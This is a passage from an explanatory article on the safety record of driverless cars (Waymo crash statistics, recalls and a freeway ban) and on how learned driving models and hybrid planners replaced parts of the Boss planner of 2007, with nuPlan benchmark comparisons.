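If police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the human rates in the last column should be divided by 0.68. The rate for Phoenix then becomes 1.96 and the rate for Los Angeles 2.54, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks. The rate for San Francisco becomes only 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Most of that gap probably reflects the benchmark's weighting towards busy central districts, where people crash more often.

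Some such weighting is reasonable because Waymo's cars do drive in those districts. But with the lower San Francisco figure, the city's reduction in injury crashes would be 64 percent instead of 90. The reductions in Phoenix (71 percent) and Los Angeles (65 percent) depend less on the choice of weighting, so they are more reliable.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure was based on only two crashes. With 21 million miles of data, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

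Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Together, the studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on the streets they serve, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

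### What the averages hide

Crashes of driverless cars cause injuries less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car without passengers. Jang, who studied crashes by all US operators, found that 28 percent of the driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures show a similar improvement.

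The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes it the right comparison for judging Waymo's effect on a city's roads, but it does not show whether Waymo drives better than an alert, sober person.

The driving record is still too short to judge deaths alone. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's true rate were half that, we would expect about three, and chance could easily hide the difference. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

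Waymo's data also leave a gap on weather, because they come from places with little snow. The five areas in its comparison do not include Denver, where the company opened driverless rides to the public in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

### The crashes that remain

Many vehicles at the 2007 qualifying event struggled most with the left turn through oncoming traffic on course A. Today's driverless cars seem to handle such turns well. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This result is less reliable than a crash rate because a language model classified the crashes from the companies' own descriptions, and its classifications matched the coded data in only 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. But Waymo's figures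 also suggest that driverless cars handle these turns well, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts.

Rear-end collisions have fallen much less. Waymo had 88 with injuries, against a benchmark of 169, and they now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the driverless car. Teoh and colleagues found 13 reportable two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind and only two in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle from behind.

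This does not settle whether the cars brake in ways that surprise people. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent below the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Jang also found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars. A stationary car may have been waiting its turn, or it may have stopped in an unexpected place, as Skynet did in 2007.

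### Deaths, recalls and a freeway ban

Two crashes did more to shape public opinion than any of these statistics. In 2018 a test vehicle from Uber's driverless programme struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, which dragged the person and probably caused further injuries. Teoh and colleagues write that the crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

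Such cases can't provide a crash rate, and Cruise published too little mileage to calculate one. But they show that Waymo's results don't apply to the whole industry. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes, 38 of them in 2023, the year it stopped operating cars without drivers.

In 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online incident register.

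These incidents show that the update left some cases unsolved, as Boss's developers had feared could happen with scenario testing. The update may still have helped, because Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone and so met far more buses after it than before.

Road works have caused more trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Three had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing all traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series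 Of Incidents*.

Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

None of this contradicts the low crash rates, because both comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result, so the crash statistics could not yet measure the danger the state acted on.

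The Urban Challenge included blocked roads, and Boss could turn round when obstacles stretched across its path. A row of cones along a closed lane is a different problem because a car can fit between them. Its software must recognise that the cones together mark the lane as closed, even though it is physically open. Boss lacked this kind of richer description of the road. The incidents alone don't show whether Waymo's perception, maps or planning was at fault.

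### How far people have adapted

Experience on public roads partly supports the Boss team's guess that people would get used to driverless cars. Waymo's cars make millions of trips among drivers with no special training, and those drivers don't appear to hit them more often than they hit one another. The Urban Challenge could not have shown this because its human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the course with driverless cars.

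Adaptation has limits, though. A police officer who signals traffic to stop overrides the normal rules and expects every driver to obey. Urmson and colleagues said a vehicle would need to interpret gestures in almost exactly this situation, which led to a recall 18 years later. The school buses are a simpler case because flashing lights and a stop arm are formal signals that programmers can anticipate.

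### Help from a distance

Boss's developers had suggested letting a vehicle in difficulty ask a person for help. Three such requests might have saved Boss about 15 minutes in the final, a rate of one request every 18 miles, or about every 80 minutes.

Waymo has adopted the idea. When one of its cars meets an unusual or difficult situation, it can contact a person for information about its surroundings. The company calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person would control the vehicle. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design since the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It also says an independent audit found the programme in line with industry best practice.

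Federal crash data reveal little about how much remote help the cars receive. Waymo lists no operator for its driverless crashes, even though it uses remote assistance, while Cruise listed a remote operator for its own. The reporting form does not separate advice from remote driving, so the companies may differ more in how they fill it out than in how their cars operate.

A large robotaxi service could not request human help as often as Boss would have. Waymo reports that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week when they had covered about 170 million miles in total. At one request every 18 miles, they would make more than 220,000 requests a week. Waymo's safety page does not include the actual number, so it is hard to judge how much of the driving still depends on people.

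Remote assistance is also too slow to prevent most sudden collisions. In 2007 Talos's planner ran out of safe paths about half a second before Talos hit Skynet, too little time for a person to receive a question, look at the scene and reply. A person might have helped minutes earlier, while Skynet sat in the junction. The low crash rates therefore depend mainly on what the car does by itself, though remote advice may keep it out of some dangerous situations.

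### Which part deserves the credit

Crash records reflect the combined effect of a service's sensors, maps, software, remote staff and choice of streets. An 80 percent fall in injury crashes would not show how much of the improvement came from detecting cyclists sooner and how much from planning better paths around them.

Some of the safety benefit of driverless cars doesn't depend on a sophisticated planner. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and never drive drunk or distracted. The same was true of Boss in 2007, so it would have avoided some common causes of human crashes, but it would also have introduced new ones.

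The company also combines almost all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that Google's test cars crashed 64 percent less than human drivers, close to the 68 percent in the 2026 study. The two figures can't be used to measure how much a decade of new software helped, because the methods differed and the later cars drove without a person on board to take over. Isolating the planner's contribution would require testing two planners in otherwise identical cars in the same traffic.

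## How learned models took over parts of the driving task

Crash records can't show whether an improvement came from a better planner or better sensors, but engineers' papers and company statements show which parts of the software have changed since Boss. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, traces the move from modular systems to end-to-end driving and cites the 2008 paper on Boss as an example of the older approach. In end-to-end driving, one trained model, or a chain of models trained together, turns sensor data into a path or into steering and pedal commands. The idea is older than Boss, and some of the early work on it was also done at Carnegie Mellon.

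### Networks that steered, 1989 to 2016

Carnegie Mellon had a learned driving model 18 years before the Urban Challenge. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. A neural network is a set of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change in small steps during training to reduce the network's errors.

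The first version of ALVINN learned from simulated images of roads. A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that it could learn in under five minutes from a person driving the university's test van. It then followed paved and unpaved roads by itself. ALVINN's task was to follow a road, so it did not have to handle other traffic or right of way.

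The chip company NVIDIA returned to the idea with a larger network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes training it to turn the image from one front camera into a steering command. The only training signal was how a person had steered, but the network still came to respond to useful features of the road, even though nobody had labelled the lane markings.

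The network had nine layers, according to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017). The first adjusted the image by a fixed formula, the next five applied filters to it, and the last three combined the results into a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The correct output is 0.02 for a bend with a radius of 50 metres and 0 for a straight road. NVIDIA meant the last three layers to act as the steering controller, but training adjusted the filters and the controller together, so there was no firm boundary between the part that found the road and the part that steered.

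### Why copying good drivers is not enough

NVIDIA's network and the 1990 version of ALVINN both used imitation learning, training a model to reproduce recorded human driving. The main weakness of this method is that the recordings contain few examples of recovering from trouble, because good drivers rarely get into it. If the network steers slightly wrong, the next image differs slightly from those in its training data. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further.

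Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error at each (invented figures). A ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions. If the car recovered immediately from every error, the drive would contain 0.06 bad decisions on average. If it never recovered, each error would spoil all the decisions after it, and the expected number of bad ones would be about

εT²/2,

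where ε is the chance of an error and T is the number of decisions. That gives 180 for the ten-minute drive, but only 1.8 for a one-minute drive. Without recovery, a drive ten times as long goes wrong a hundred times as much. Real networks fall somewhere in between, because they can correct some of their errors.

To teach the network to correct drift, NVIDIA added cameras on the left and right of the car. A side camera records what the centre camera would record if the car had shifted sideways in its lane (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). NVIDIA paired these pictures with steering that would bring the car back, so the network had examples of recovery even though the human driver had never drifted.

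### How ChauffeurNet added mistakes to the training data

Side cameras help with drifting, but not with avoiding a parked car. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried a broader solution in *ChauffeurNet*, in which they trained only a planner. A separate perception system detected the surrounding objects, and other software drew them as boxes on a top-down image covering 80 metres by 80 metres, along with the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and planned route. From this image, the network produced ten points that described the car's path for the next two seconds. A conventional controller then operated the steering and brakes. The network did the work of Boss's behavioural layer and much of its motion planner.

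The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving, cut into some 26 million examples. Even with that much data, plain imitation failed. The model hit parked cars or got stuck behind ones it could have passed.

The network could also learn to rely too heavily on the car's past movement, which was part of its input. In the recordings, a car that stops at a stop sign is already slowing down as it approaches. A network can match the recordings by continuing to brake whenever the car is braking, without using the sign. When such a network drives, nothing makes it start braking, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues removed the past movement from half the examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

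To teach recovery, they altered recorded paths. They moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. They allowed some of these paths to leave the road or hit other cars, and then added penalties, called losses, for doing so. The collision loss was

L = (1/N) Σ B × O,

summed over the N pixels of the top-down picture. B is the model's probability that its own car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 if another object is there and 0 if not. If the predicted position overlaps a parked car by 50 pixels, with a probability of 0.8 at each, the sum is 40. A path that misses the car reduces it to zero. The altered paths were essential because the original recordings contained no collisions for the model to learn from.

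For some randomly chosen examples, they also switched off the reward for imitation, leaving only the penalties and a few related training tasks. They tested the results in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When started off course on a bend, the plain imitation model never recovered, while the final model always did. The final model hit a parked car in 10 percent of the variations, and the others hit it in about half. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable because the car started too fast.

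These small tests, designed by the developers, show that the remedies worked, but they don't measure how well the model would drive in a city. The model also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs. But it couldn't make U-turns, sometimes got stuck at low speed, and occasionally tried to pass slow vehicles too aggressively. Its input covered only 40 metres to each side, which was too short for some merges. Boss had to check about 131 metres of road before joining a 30 mph lane. Bansal and colleagues judged the model "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches".

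### Waymo's foundation model

In October 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, spoke of "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model" (Waymo, 2024). A foundation model is a large network that developers adapt to several jobs. Fourteen months later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described the model as the basis of the company's driving software. Waymo uses it to drive, simulate traffic and judge driving quality.

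One component of Waymo's driving model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes in camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this component can prompt the car to turn round. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce its output.

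The components of Waymo's model exchange learned numerical summaries, which can carry more detail than Boss's object list, and engineers can train all the components together. The model also produces a readable description of objects and roads, which Waymo uses in a separate validation layer to check each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward and penalty, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. Neither post gives the limits or the share of paths that the layer rejects, so there is little evidence of how effective the check is.

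Waymo once trained its driving software mainly on human driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed its human-driven ones. One model flags poor driving in the records, and the company generates better alternatives for training. The software also learns by reinforcement in simulation, where other cars react to it, which they did not do in MIT's 2007 simulator. Waymo (2026) describes a newer simulator that generates camera and lidar data, so the company can rehearse events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way.

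### Tesla's single network

Tesla went further in removing the boundaries between modules. Until early 2024, its city driving software was modular, with hand-written rules for many exceptions. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced most of that system with one network, according to the Chinese commentator 不举手就发言 (2026), in *Tesla的FSD凭什么领先？*. Tesla made the same change for motorway driving in late 2024.

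In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), said that the network takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the car's movement and navigation instructions, and outputs the next steering and acceleration command. Thirty seconds of input amount to roughly two billion tokens, the units into which the data are divided, and the network must reduce them to two numbers. Elluswamy acknowledged that a network can easily learn a misleading correlation from so much input.

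This account comes from talks by a company executive, and Tesla has published less about how the system works than NVIDIA has about Alpamayo. Some announcements reveal even less about how the car chooses what to do. According to Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, Elon Musk wrote in November 2026 that a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) generates the video picture of the road shown in version 15's driving view.

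### Models that explain a decision in words

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and text, writes a short reason for its decision, and produces a path. NVIDIA built it on a model it had trained to answer questions about images of the physical world. In road tests it responded in 99 milliseconds, and in simulation it left the road 35 percent less often than a version that produced only paths.

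The paper documents the design down to the equations, but that does not mean cars on sale use it. Techedt's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that NVIDIA intends Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller networks. The company announced a larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 1 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It has 34 billion parameters, including 2 billion in the part that produces the path, according to NVIDIA's technical description. These models are tools for developers, so they are weaker evidence about everyday driving than a system already in service.

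Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, also favours end-to-end learning. In 2024 it presented LINGO-2, a model that drives and comments on its driving in English.

### What replaced each part of Boss

| Function | Boss in 2007 | Learned replacement | What engineers still specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Rules about shape and movement | Tesla's network (2024), Waymo's combined sensor model (described in 2025) | Sensors, object types, map format |
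| Predicting others | Assumption that cars follow lanes | Waymo's decoder (2025), or no separate step in Tesla's network | Outputs for training and checking |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | State machines | ChauffeurNet in research (2018), Tesla (2024), Waymo (2025) | Rewards, penalties, legal checks |
| Computing a path | Candidate paths and lattice search | The same networks, and Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | Vehicle equations, physical limits |

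The dates are when descriptions of the systems were published, except for Tesla's, which is a release date. Waymo may have used learned components on the road well before it described them.

Boss did not identify objects as cars, because anything that moved on the course was a vehicle. Developers of later cars trained separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo found its separate models hard to maintain and merged them into fewer, larger ones. Tesla's system no longer requires a list of objects, but the company's engineers can make the network produce one.

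Boss predicted other cars' movements by assuming that drivers would keep to their lanes. Elluswamy showed a clip in which a car began to spin and the Tesla behind it braked at about 4 metres per second squared before the spinning car had hit the barrier and bounced back. Boss's assumption would have led to the wrong prediction that the spinning car would stay in its lane. A single clip chosen by Tesla can't show how often the network gets such cases right, but it does illustrate what a prediction learned from many rare events might add.

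Developers have moved from writing conditions for choosing a manoeuvre to training models on examples, though they can still define the categories by hand. Boss's programmers wrote the conditions for each manoeuvre. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's researchers defined 15 driving decisions, such as yielding, changing lanes and stopping at a line, and annotators labelled recorded clips with the decision and its cause. The annotators had to mark the moment of decision first and could cite only what had been visible until then. Otherwise, someone who had watched the whole clip might attribute the braking to a pedestrian who had not yet stepped out.

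Some of Boss's mathematics survives in path planning. Like Boss's planner, Alpamayo-R1 describes a path by its curvature and uses a model of the vehicle to work out where the path leads. It predicts 64 pairs of acceleration a and curvature κ, a tenth of a second apart. Fixed equations turn these into movement:

new speed = v + a Δt

new heading = θ + κ v Δt + ½ κ a Δt²

If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a = −2 and κ = 0.02, then after a tenth of a second its speed is 9.8 metres per second and it has turned by 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. The network outputs a and κ, but it can't produce a path in which the car slides sideways, because the equations have no term for sideways motion. NVIDIA's researchers found that predicting these values worked better than predicting positions directly, which made training sensitive to sensor noise.

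The choice of route has changed least. ChauffeurNet received its route from a separate router, Tesla's network takes navigation instructions as input, and Alpamayo-R1 can do the same, so a mission planner like Boss's could still choose the route for any of them.

### One four-way stop, two planners

If a driverless car reaches a four-way stop two seconds after a car on its left and one second before a car on its right, it should go second.

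Boss sorted the occupied stop lines by arrival time, so if a car on its left had arrived first, Boss would wait for it and then go. This required stop lines on its map, a tracker that could locate front bumpers, and distances and times its programmers had chosen, but no recordings of people taking turns.

The rule fails when a driver does something it does not cover. Boss's software registered arrivals in an area that reached 4 metres back from the stop line, so if the driver on the left stopped 5 metres short, Boss would go first. If that driver stopped at the line and waved Boss through, Boss would keep waiting because it couldn't interpret the gesture.

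An engineer could find the first fault by replaying the run in TROCS, which Electronic Design describes as the team's software for turning Boss's data into animations. The replay would show a waiting car with no arrival time. The engineer could extend the area to 6 metres, but a second car in the queue might then be given the first car's place. The team would have to repeat its intersection tests before keeping the change.

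At an intersection with stop signs, a learned planner needs input that goes back far enough to show which car arrived first. Elluswamy gives stop signs as an example of why Tesla's network needs a history. ChauffeurNet's input covered only the last second of other vehicles' movement. Once the cars on the left and right had both been stopped for longer than that, the input showed the same positions whichever had arrived first, so more training could not have taught the model to work out the order.

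With enough history and recordings, a network might learn to count the car that stopped short, or to respond to a wave, because human drivers do both. It might also learn a shortcut. If drivers in most of the recordings set off about three seconds after stopping, the network could match them by waiting three seconds and then going. That would usually work, but the car would pull out in front of a driver on the left who was slow to start.

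Such a network has no arrival list to inspect, so the engineer has to experiment. One test is to remove the car on the left from a simulated replay. If the planner still waits exactly three seconds, it is probably not responding to that car. Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet this way, with and without stop signs and other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in every test.

Extra outputs can help locate a fault. If Tesla's network is prompted for nearby objects and its output omits the car on the left, the fault is probably in perception. If the output includes that car, the fault is more likely in the decision. This is only a clue, because the extra outputs do not control the Tesla.

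Alpamayo-R1 could write that it is yielding because the other car arrived first, which is easier to read, but the written reason may not match the path it plans. NVIDIA's researchers had to train the model specifically to keep the two consistent, and report that this improved consistency by 37 percent. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) instead explained a learned planner from the outside, using CW-Net to express its behaviour in concepts that people understand. On a real car, CW-Net helped the human driver predict more accurately what the planner would do.

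To fix the fault, the engineer would collect recordings in which the driver on the left is slow to start, retrain the network and replay the failure. Tesla replays old failures in a simulator that generates video. But retraining changes weights that the network also uses on motorways and in car parks, so the engineer has to retest driving in those places too. Boss's arrival rule ran only at intersections, which limited what a change to it could break directly.

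### The case for learning and the case for limits

Elluswamy's best example of why driving decisions should be learned is a puddle in the road. Drivers should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but they may briefly use it to avoid deep water if it is empty and they can see far enough ahead. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Programmers don't need to write a rule for each combination, because they can have the software score every option, as Boss's planner did. But someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize driving through a puddle compared with each metre driven in the oncoming lane.

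Tesla tried that modular approach first. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that the modular software had been much easier to debug, but that the team could not write down what people want from a driver. Even the right moment to brake for an obstacle varies with speed and situation. A network trained on human driving can learn these preferences from examples, and it can use details that no module has a category for. In Elluswamy's clips, a Tesla waits for chickens crossing the road but drives around geese that are standing still.

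The argument for explicit limits is that even thousands of passed tests, like crash-free miles, can't rule out a rare failure. A speed limit written into the software applies to every path the network could produce, tested or not, as long as the check works. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button.

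*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, August 2026) illustrates the worry. It reports a driver's account of a Tesla running version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The rule for a crossing is simple to write, but a written check might not have prevented the incident, because the system would also have needed to detect that the crossing was active. Waymo has a separate check for traffic law, and its cars still drove past stopped school buses.

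Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. Waymo has invested in lidar and detailed maps, while Tesla has sold millions of cars that have neither.

The companies' systems differ less than the slogans suggest. Waymo trains its components together, as supporters of end-to-end driving recommend, and Tesla trains its network to produce readable descriptions of the scene. When NVIDIA announced its Alpamayo models, it said it supplements them with a separate safety system called Halos.

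In 2018, Bansal and colleagues had suggested a simple way to combine learned driving with written rules. Their network, ChauffeurNet, gave a probability to each possible next position of the car, and therefore to different speeds. Suppose the speed limit is 30 miles per hour, and the network gives a 50 percent probability to 34 miles per hour, 30 percent to 29 and 20 percent to 26. A written rule removes the first option, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 60 and 40 percent. The network still controls how the car drives within the limit, and an engineer can change the limit without retraining the network.

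## Experiments that compare hand-written and learned planners

Researchers compare planners by running each one in the same simulated car and scenes, which isolates the planner's effect on driving. No known experiment of this kind has included Boss's software, but researchers have tested planners that work on similar principles. In 2023, one of these drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

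### How a good score can hide bad driving

An open-loop test compares a planner's path with the path a human driver took in a recording, so the planner's choices don't affect where the car goes. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left every half second. In an open-loop test, every plan starts from the human's position, so the error half a second ahead is never more than 10 centimetres, which looks excellent. In a closed-loop test, the drift adds up, and after 15 seconds the car is 3 metres too far left, possibly in the path of oncoming traffic. If a second planner drove perfectly in the right-hand lane where the human chose the left one, its open-loop error would be a whole lane's width.

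*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a scene in which a learned planner correctly predicted the human driver's lane but veered off the road once it had to drive. A rule-based planner took a different lane from the human and stayed on the road.

Later planners show the same mismatch. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven later planners and found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. UniAD, a learned system, had the smallest distance, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score.

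### The 2023 nuPlan result

Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything around it, so perception errors don't affect the results.

nuPlan gives three scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner predicts the human's path over eight seconds. The two closed-loop scores combine progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, and a serious failure, such as causing a crash with another vehicle, usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for keeping a safe distance:

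acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. In an invented example, a is 1 metre per second squared, v₀ is 15 metres per second, δ is 4 and s\* is 20 metres. At 10 metres per second with a 40-metre gap, the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. With a 20-metre gap it slows at 0.2 metres per second squared, and with a 10-metre gap it brakes at 3.2.

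IDM can also drive the car under test. Dauner and colleagues extended it into a planner called PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It predicts that everything else will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It applies IDM with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, along the centre line and along lines 1 metre to either side. This gives 15 candidates.
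4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate with a model of the car and its controller.
5. It scores them for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

The researchers compared it with other planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types:

| Planner | Kind | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
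|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned addition | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Even plain IDM drove better than the learned planners. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it used only the centre line and the car's own recent movement and had no information about other vehicles.

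The nuPlan challenge of 2023 ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores. PDM-Closed alone would have averaged about 76 on Val14, well below the 87 and 85 of two rival entries in the challenge. The team therefore added a neural network that adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller did not use. The car drove the same way, but its open-loop score, which measures how closely the planned path matches a human driver's, doubled. An early version of this hybrid, in which hand-written rules still determined all of the driving, won with 90 points. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

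### What PDM-Closed shares with Boss

Dauner and colleagues list the 2008 paper on Boss among earlier work on rule-based planning. Like Boss when it drives on roads, PDM-Closed finds a route on a map, follows the centre of the lane, generates alternatives to either side, checks them with a model of the vehicle and chooses one using a hand-written score.

PDM-Closed evaluates path and speed together, whereas Boss's behavioural layer set the speed separately. But Boss could do much more. PDM-Closed can't change lanes and has no procedures like Boss's for reversing out of trouble. Its predictions are also cruder, because they don't account for other cars following the bends in their lanes, as Boss's did. nuPlan also supplies PDM-Closed with error-free information that Boss had to work out from its own sensors.

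One objection to the result is that PDM-Closed's scoring closely resembles nuPlan's, so the planner was partly choosing whatever would earn points. This probably accounts for only a small part of its success, since IDM scores no candidates and still beat the learned planners. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) later built a rule-based planner with its own scoring that got 90 in both closed-loop versions of Val14, only two or three points below PDM-Closed.

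### How learned planners caught up

The learned planners of 2023 mostly imitated recorded driving. Newer ones use better models. Diffusion Planner, for example, starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible path. Some newer planners learn by practising in simulation.

Imitation still left a weakness. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that Diffusion Planner lost about seven points on Val14 when the surrounding traffic reacted, while PDM-Closed lost less than one. They trained their own planner, CaRL, by reinforcement learning instead, with a simple reward at each step:

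reward = share of the route completed × penalty factors − terminal penalty

CaRL, a learned planner, is rewarded for completing its route. Speeding reduces the reward, and a collision ends the drive. Earlier designs rewarded a car for matching the speed, position and heading that a hand-written planner would choose. With one such reward, cars sometimes learned to wait at green lights because they could earn more by stopping correctly at the next red light. CaRL's reward removes that incentive because a route can be completed only once. CaRL scored 90.6 in reactive traffic, which was 1.5 points below the hand-written planner PDM-Closed.

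*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner without any human driving data. In its simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controlled up to 150 road users at a time, each with its own goals and driving style, so some were cautious and others ran red lights. The network learned from all of them over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, which took under ten days on one eight-processor machine. Without any training on nuPlan, the resulting planner scored 93.8 in reactive traffic on Val14, more than PDM-Closed.

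The table combines scores compiled in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) with CaRL's scores. InterPlan is a harder set of 80 scenes based on nuPlan, including crashed cars, jaywalkers and construction zones.

| Planner | Kind | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
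| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Combined | 94.26 | 92.90 | – |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive\* | Combined | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Combined | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Mosaic takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rules added. Hand-written code rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds and picks the higher-scoring path from what is left. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. On Val14, the collision check reduced the collisions Mosaic caused from 40 to 16. Choosing between two planners did not reduce collisions further but improved the driving score. In InterPlan's scenarios with crashed cars, each planner alone scored zero and the combination scored 29.8.

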